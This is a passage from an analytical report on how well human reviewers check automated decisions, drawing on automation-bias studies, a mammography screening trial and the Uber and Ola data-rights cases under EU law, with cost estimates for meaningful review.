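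The mix of real and harmless cases also affects how quickly people respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning sounds played with road videos. When a sound came as the hazard appeared, people took 0.28 seconds on average to respond if every clip had a hazard, and 1.67 seconds if only half did. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so not all of the delay comes from the harmless clips. A delay of about a second matters far less to a reviewer than to a driver at 50 mph.

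Filtering makes the problem much worse among the cleared clips. In the phone example, only about 1 in 20,000 cleared clips shows a phone. That is far rarer than anything in the dash-cam experiments, so people who check a sample may stop expecting to find one.

This weakens the guarantee from a clean sample. The earlier limit of about 3/*n* on the miss rate holds only if reviewers recognise every offence among the *n* clips they check. If they overlook a share *m*, the limit becomes

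highest likely miss rate = 3 / [*n* × (1 − *m*)]

If reviewers overlook 57% of offences, as the volunteers did with hazards at 1%, the limit for 3,000 clips rises from 0.1% to 0.23%.

A fleet can estimate *m* by hiding known offences in the sample. If reviewers find 40 of 50 hidden phone clips, *m* is about 20% and the limit becomes 0.125%. That limit is probably too low, because the fleet can only hide offences that someone has already recognised, and the ones the software missed may be harder to see.

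### How readily people accept a wrong answer

Reviewers of flagged clips face a different problem, because they already know what the software concluded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can make people act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

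*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, first alone and then with advice from software. In 67 of 560 aided judgements, an expert followed advice that put the answer on the other side of a 25% threshold from their first estimate. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. By this measure, the experts would have done slightly better without the software.

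The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all 560 judgements. This percentage understates the danger of wrong advice, because in many of the 560 the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake, so no harmful change was possible. Under time pressure, the experts gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but their final estimates were further from the truth. A review centre that hurries its staff through a backlog might therefore get worse decisions without seeing an increase in the number of wrong decisions it traces to the software.

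The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. Dash-cam companies that ask managers to give a reason for dismissing an alert therefore discourage them from clearing the driver if accepting the alert takes only one click. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance.

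Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Paid video reviewers fall between these two groups, since they know the task but may have a target to meet and rarely know the driver.

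Software that defers to a person when it is unsure often hides its own answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a study with clinicians in which hiding these answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases. One possible reason is that people take a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fleet that tries this should therefore count the offences its reviewers miss as well as the false accusations they prevent.

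*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify aircraft before and after they receive advice. The researchers randomly vary whether the advice is right, whether it supposedly comes from an AI system or a human analyst, and how thoroughly that adviser has been tested. A fleet operator could run a similar experiment with clips instead of aircraft to measure how much its reviewers defer, and whether they defer to the software in particular or also to a colleague who answers first.

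### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Accepting every answer makes a reviewer useless, but overruling good answers does active harm. Suppose that the software is right in a share *a* of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share *k* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Then

accuracy together = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*k*

The reviewer improves on the software only if (1 − *a*)*k* is greater than *a* × *s*, where *a* is the share of cases the software gets right, *k* is the share of its mistakes the reviewer catches, and *s* is the share of its correct answers the reviewer spoils. The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct answers the reviewer can spoil before making the results worse. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the limit is 5.6% of correct answers when the software is right 90% of the time, and 0.5% when it is right 99% of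 the time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combination was more likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperformed the AI. The experiments predate today's models, so which of the two is better at a given task may have changed.

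This finding is mainly a warning for fleets that ask people to re-check every result from an accurate detector. It does not count against reviewing alerts when most of them are false. In the phone example, the software is right about only 9% of the clips it flags, so *a* is 0.09 and even a mediocre reviewer will improve the result. Reviewers are likely to add most where they have information the software lacks, such as whether a delivery deadline was realistic.

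### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this work, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

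Green also objects that a reviewer who cannot catch the errors may do more harm than having no reviewer. The reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets "vendors and agencies" avoid responsibility for the damage. For example, a camera company could advertise that people review its alerts, and a fleet could buy the system because of that promise. If a driver were then wrongly dismissed, the company could blame the manager who accepted the alert, and the manager could blame the company's reviewer.

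He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human check works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

Green's argument is strong against a rule that merely requires a person to be present, but weaker as a reason to remove the person. In the phone example, a reviewer who caught only half of the 999 false alarms would still keep about 500 of them off drivers' records. The studies of experts doing their own work also suggest that some people resist bad advice fairly well. Green's proposal would let an agency keep its reviewers if it showed that they made a difference. Queensland would need to publish more to show this, since it reports how many cases its reviewers reject but not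 how often the reviewers are wrong.

The proposal is also limited in practice, because public approval might work for a state's roadside cameras, but a haulage firm that buys dash cams has no public to consult. The nearest equivalent would be for the firm to show the evidence to its drivers or their union before installing the cameras.

### A breast-screening trial that tested the outcome

Swedish breast screening has produced the kind of evidence Green asks for. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other group, software scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored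 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

In a randomized trial of mammography screening, AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers without more false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. If every woman in the control group had exactly two readings, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12 per woman, so about one in eight still had two. The screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity) in both groups, according to epocrates.

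Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so finding more does not prove that screening is better. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93.

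The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, though AusDoc's headline calls it a 12% cut. The trial was designed to test whether the new method was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it was. That is still a good result, because it means radiologists can do a little over half the reading without missing appreciably more of the cancers that matter.

### What a fleet could learn from it

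MASAI supports giving the riskiest cases a second reviewer. It didn't test letting software clear cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images. A fleet that followed the design exactly would need someone to watch all of its footage. A more realistic version would give every alert one reviewer, and a second if the alert could lead to a driver's dismissal, but the clips the software cleared would still go unchecked.

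The trial also does not separate the effect of sharing out the readings from the effect of highlighting suspicious areas, so a dash-cam company that copied only the risk score might not get the same benefit.

A fleet could copy the randomisation by assigning drivers by lot to different review systems and comparing their later crashes or insurance claims, which come to light whether or not the software flagged anything. However, the trial would need many drivers. Suppose that 10% of drivers have a claim each year and better review would reduce this to 8% (both figures are invented). The fleet would need about 3,200 drivers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A firm with 1,000 drivers would have to run the trial for more than six years, but a supplier whose cameras are in hundreds of thousands of vehicles could do it in months.

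Claims would show whether a review system makes the roads safer, but not whether it treats drivers correctly. When a radiologist suspects cancer, a biopsy can usually confirm it or rule it out, and most women recalled by mistake soon learn that they are healthy. There is no equivalent test for a driver flagged for risky driving. If he drives for another year without a crash, the alert may have been false, he may have been lucky, or the coaching that followed may have worked.

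For simple questions, such as whether a driver held a phone, a fleet can stage clips with known answers, which are almost as reliable a check as a biopsy. For "aggressive" or "careless" driving, the best it can do is have several people independently judge the full video, with the driver's account and the day's schedule but without the software's label. If they disagree as often as the Virginia Tech coders did with their seniors, the category is too vague to justify penalising anyone.

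## Uber and Ola drivers in court: when a human check counts in law

A driver who loses work because of an automated assessment can sometimes ask a court whether anyone really checked it. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, a ride-hailing company from Bangalore, did so in Amsterdam because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group, brought the cases for members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Some of the drivers said that Uber's software had flagged them for fraud and deactivated their accounts. Uber answered that its staff had made those decisions. The District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 after examining the same procedure.

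### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly agreed. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own account, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

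Whether the article applies depends largely on the word "solely". If any human check counted, a company could avoid the article by having an employee approve every decision without examining it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the cases (Metikoš, 2023), explains that European regulators therefore count only meaningful human intervention by someone able to change the decision.

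Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to see the data a company holds on them and, if a decision about them was fully automated, to receive meaningful information about its logic. Drivers' groups complained in 2021 that the District Court required drivers to prove that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. This is hard for a driver to prove if they have received only a message on their phone and cannot know who looked at the file.

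### Two reviewers in Kraków

According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to the drivers' data. Two members of a risk team then followed protocols to decide each case, and Uber closed an account only if both agreed. It told the drivers that the decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back.

In March 2021 the District Court found this procedure sufficient, holding that the human intervention was meaningful because two employees had to agree (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). Software alone imposed the temporary block that followed a fraud signal, but the court thought the block was too short to affect a driver significantly.

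As with Queensland's pairs of reviewers, a second person adds little if they look at the same evidence as the first. A GPS trace shows the same long detour whether the driver was padding the fare or avoiding a closed road, but the driver could quickly explain the reason.

In its judgment of 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal looked at what the reviewers had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and that nobody from Uber had personal contact with the drivers or heard their side before it closed their accounts. Uber said that staff had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation.

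Turner (2023), a barrister who worked with the drivers' lawyer, points out that this overturned the District Court's finding. The appeal court set no minimum time for a review and did not require a conversation in every case. It also refused one driver's request, so the risk team's involvement did not lead to the same result in every case. Drivers benefited most from Uber having to produce evidence about its reviewers, since only Uber could have it. An employer that wants to rely on human review should therefore record what the reviewer looked at, whether the driver had a say and how often reviewers overrule the software.

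In a separate case, the District Court ruled even more favourably for drivers. It declared a group of deactivations automated and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling is a weaker precedent, however, because Uber failed to appear and the court gave judgment by default, without hearing the argument about human reviewers.

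### Fines, fares and fraud scores

The drivers also asked about smaller decisions than closing an account. In 2021 the District Court found that Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions under Article 22. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier case where a court had found this about workers, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). If a deduction from pay is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, losing a bonus because of a dash-cam score might be too, though a short talk with a supervisor probably isn't.

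The District Court sided with Uber on ride matching, the process by which software offers a passenger to a driver. It accepted that the process was automated but held that it did not affect drivers significantly. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber had to explain how it assigned rides and set fares, and Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores", which Ola used to allocate work and fares, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

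Both companies argued that explaining a decision would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information, and that withholding all of it was neither proportionate nor necessary. The companies had to name the factors behind a decision and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* records that Uber again cited trade secrets and said a human team had reviewed the decisions.

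The Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the companies on one important point, holding that the right to an explanation under Article 15 covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator granted a request for an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a competent reviewer no longer owes the driver an explanation, even though the driver may need it to point out what the reviewer missed.

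### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far came from a regulator, the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. The authority found that software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had sometimes permanently removed those with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

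Uber has appealed. It says it gave up the practices years ago, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports, and it denies ever automating permanent deactivations. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. About 120,000 people drove for Uber in Europe at the time of an earlier infringement, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. If the number was similar in 2021, roughly one driver in 950 lost an account over low ratings that year.

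That figure supports Uber's claim that the fine is disproportionate, but it leaves out everyone the software suspended temporarily. The authority has not published how many there were. The authority's finding conflicts with the District Court's view in 2021 that a temporary block does too little harm to count. For a driver who lives week to week, four days without fares can mean a missed rent payment, so the authority has the better argument, at least for blocks that last longer than a few hours.

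### When the score is already the decision

In the Amsterdam cases, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Many fleets instead buy a score from a supplier and leave the decision to their own managers. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain anything, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

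The same reasoning probably applies to driver scores. If a dash-cam supplier rates a driver 31 out of 100 and the haulage firm nearly always dismisses drivers below 40, the supplier's calculation may already be the decision under Article 22. The supplier could then owe the driver an explanation, and the firm could not defend the dismissal just by pointing to a manager's signature. A manager who uses the score only to choose whose footage to watch, and then judges the footage, is in a much safer legal position.

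The court did not say how often a manager must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. In the German case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. But a high rate of agreement can result from either good or poor checking. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals and managers approve 980. If only 20 recommendations were wrong and the managers stopped those 20, they caught every error. If 200 were wrong, they caught at most a tenth of them.

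A firm could test whether its human review is real by having managers judge some cases before they see the score. If they would dismiss only half of the drivers based on the footage alone, but nearly all of them after seeing the score, then the score is determining the outcome. The test would require a few dozen cases at most, so it would add little work.

### What the driver must be told

In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice considered what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough,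 but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

For a driver accused of fraud, such an explanation might be: "On 14 of your last 200 trips, you drove at least a third further than the suggested route. If you had done this on only 8 trips, we would not have closed your account." The driver can check these trips against a diary and answer that ten of them went past the same roadworks.

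Disclosing the threshold also tells a dishonest driver that eight detours are safe, so Uber has a real reason to worry about disclosure. The court ruled that a company must give the information it wants to protect to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. This protects the company's fraud rules better than full disclosure would, but it is slow, and few drivers will go to court over a suspension. A company could give the driver the 14 trips and their dates but withhold the threshold, which would let an honest driver answer the accusation without helping a dishonest one much.

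### Stricter rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes beyond Article 22 for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform can no longer rely on the exceptions for contracts or consent. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its software, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not punish them for doing so, which matters because an employer may see a reviewer who often overrules the software as slow or lenient.

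The directive also sets time limits:

| What the driver can demand | When the platform must provide it |
|---|---|
| Written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing the account | At the latest on the day the decision takes effect |
| A reasoned written reply to a request for review | Within two weeks of the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringed the driver's rights | Without delay, and within two weeks at most |

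If the platform cannot correct the decision, it has to offer compensation. Workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions that software supported but did not make. This fills the gap that Metikoš criticised, but only for platform workers. A lorry driver with an ordinary job at a haulage firm still depends on the GDPR and national employment law.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are behind. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft act, but its main provisions are not expected to take effect until 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft by late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents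 the German states, asked the government for a bill. *From gig to guarantee*, an undated guide by the law firm CMS, reports that Hungary had taken no steps.

The EU's AI Act will cover ordinary employers too. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers or to decide on promotion and dismissal, a category that includes many driver scores. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Act may not cover a simple rule such as "flag any stop above 0.65 g", because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

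The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made automation easier in Britain, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked. It amended the British version of Article 22, so companies may now take most significant decisions automatically, provided that they inform the person and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a fully automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a symbolic reviewer still doesn't count. But drivers now more often have to object before anyone looks at their case.

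The EU may move in the same direction. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. A company could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### How much time a real review takes

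None of these laws specifies how long a review should take, but a rough estimate can show how much staff time a platform saves with a quick approval. If two employees each look at a summary for one minute, the approval takes two minutes of staff time. A real review would take 90 minutes if one employee spent 30 minutes on the trip data, 30 minutes hearing the driver and 15 minutes writing reasons, and a colleague then spent 15 minutes on the file. That is 45 times as much staff time as the quick approval.

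For a platform with 120,000 drivers, the total depends on how many cases it reviews:

| Cases a year | Quick approval | Real review | Full-time reviewers for real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 (low ratings in 2021, on Uber's figure) | 4 hours | 189 hours | 0.13 |
| 1,200 (1% of drivers) | 40 hours | 1,800 hours | 1.2 |
| 6,000 (5% of drivers) | 200 hours | 9,000 hours | 6 |
| 120,000 (one temporary block per driver) | 4,000 hours | 180,000 hours | 120 |

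Only the first number of cases comes from Uber. Each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, so one person could have given all 126 drivers a real review in less than seven weeks. The number of cases is therefore a poor reason for closing accounts without a real review. Reviewing even 6,000 cases would cost only €360,000 at an assumed €40 an hour, or €3 a year for each driver on the platform.

A real review would cost €60 per case on these assumptions. If a wrongful closure costs a driver €6,000 in lost earnings, the review is worth its cost if it prevents more than one wrongful closure in every 100 cases. But a platform that looks only at its own budget will choose the quick approval, because it pays for the review while the driver bears the loss. Fines and compensation move some of that loss onto the platform.

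The real conflict between speed and oversight is over temporary blocks, because fully reviewing each one would take 120 people (last row of the table). The companies' case for acting automatically is also strongest here. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk or has attacked her, the platform should not let him pick up the next passenger while someone reviews the report. Someone using a stolen account can also run up false fares faster than staff can investigate them. Even the Dutch regulator has called automated decisions indispensable in practice, with large gains in efficiency but also large risks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), although its advice was about public bodies, where the law can authorise such decisions.

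Drivers reply that a block stops their income at once, often over a suspicion they have had no chance to answer. How urgently a platform needs to act also varies greatly. Uber's software flagged some drivers for suspected needless detours or for accepting trips they did not seem to intend to complete. These are matters of money, so a platform can refund an inflated fare the next day and withhold the disputed amount from the driver in the meantime, while letting the driver keep working.

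A platform could meet most of both sides' concerns by handling blocks in two stages. First, an employee would spend two minutes on each case, stopping the driver at once if someone might be in danger but leaving the account open in a dispute over a fare. The full 90-minute review would follow for any driver who objected and before any permanent closure. Keeping one employee on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about six people. Checking 120,000 blocks would fill less than half of that time, though a busy Saturday night would need more than one employee on duty. If a quarter of the blocked drivers objected, their reviews would take another 30 people.

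Night staff cannot establish in two minutes whether a driver cheated, but they may be able to tell a report of violence from a report of a detour. The courts will have to settle whether such a quick decision meets the directive's requirement that a human make it. A platform would have a better case if its records showed that the night staff often left accounts open.

The two-week limit for a reply also favours the platform. A driver who earns €600 a week may lose €1,200 before receiving an answer, even if the accusation was plainly wrong. Paying drivers their usual earnings for any unfounded block would remove this loss and give the platform a reason to review the case sooner.

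### Drivers who never complain

A platform saves the most time if it reviews only the decisions that drivers contest, but this works well only if wrongly accused drivers do contest them. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention when a system makes a decision about them. Others may know about the right but not trust the company, struggle to write in the language, or have found other work before a reply could arrive.

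Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts a year and is wrong about 100 of them. If 30 of those 100 drivers appeal and the reviewers recognise 24 of the mistakes, 76 innocent drivers stay locked out. Counting only successful appeals, the platform might report an error rate of 2.4% when the true rate was 10%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate further without preventing any mistakes.

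Some drivers cannot appeal because they never learn that anything happened. Drivers notice when their account is closed, but those whom the software rates as likely frauds may just receive fewer or worse offers of work. Ola's scores fed into that kind of decision, and a driver would have no way to tell whether a bad score or low demand was the cause. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a collective action now claiming that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. An individual driver could hardly have brought this claim, since showing a pattern would have required data from many others.

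The platform can check for wrongful account closures that drivers did not contest. It could pick 300 uncontested closures at random and have people who had not handled the case before review each one in full, which would take 450 hours. If one in ten uncontested closures were wrong, the sample would put the error rate at about 7% to 13%. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and this review could be part of that evaluation. The reviewers would have to call the drivers, because a file that contains only the software's evidence will usually support the software's conclusion.
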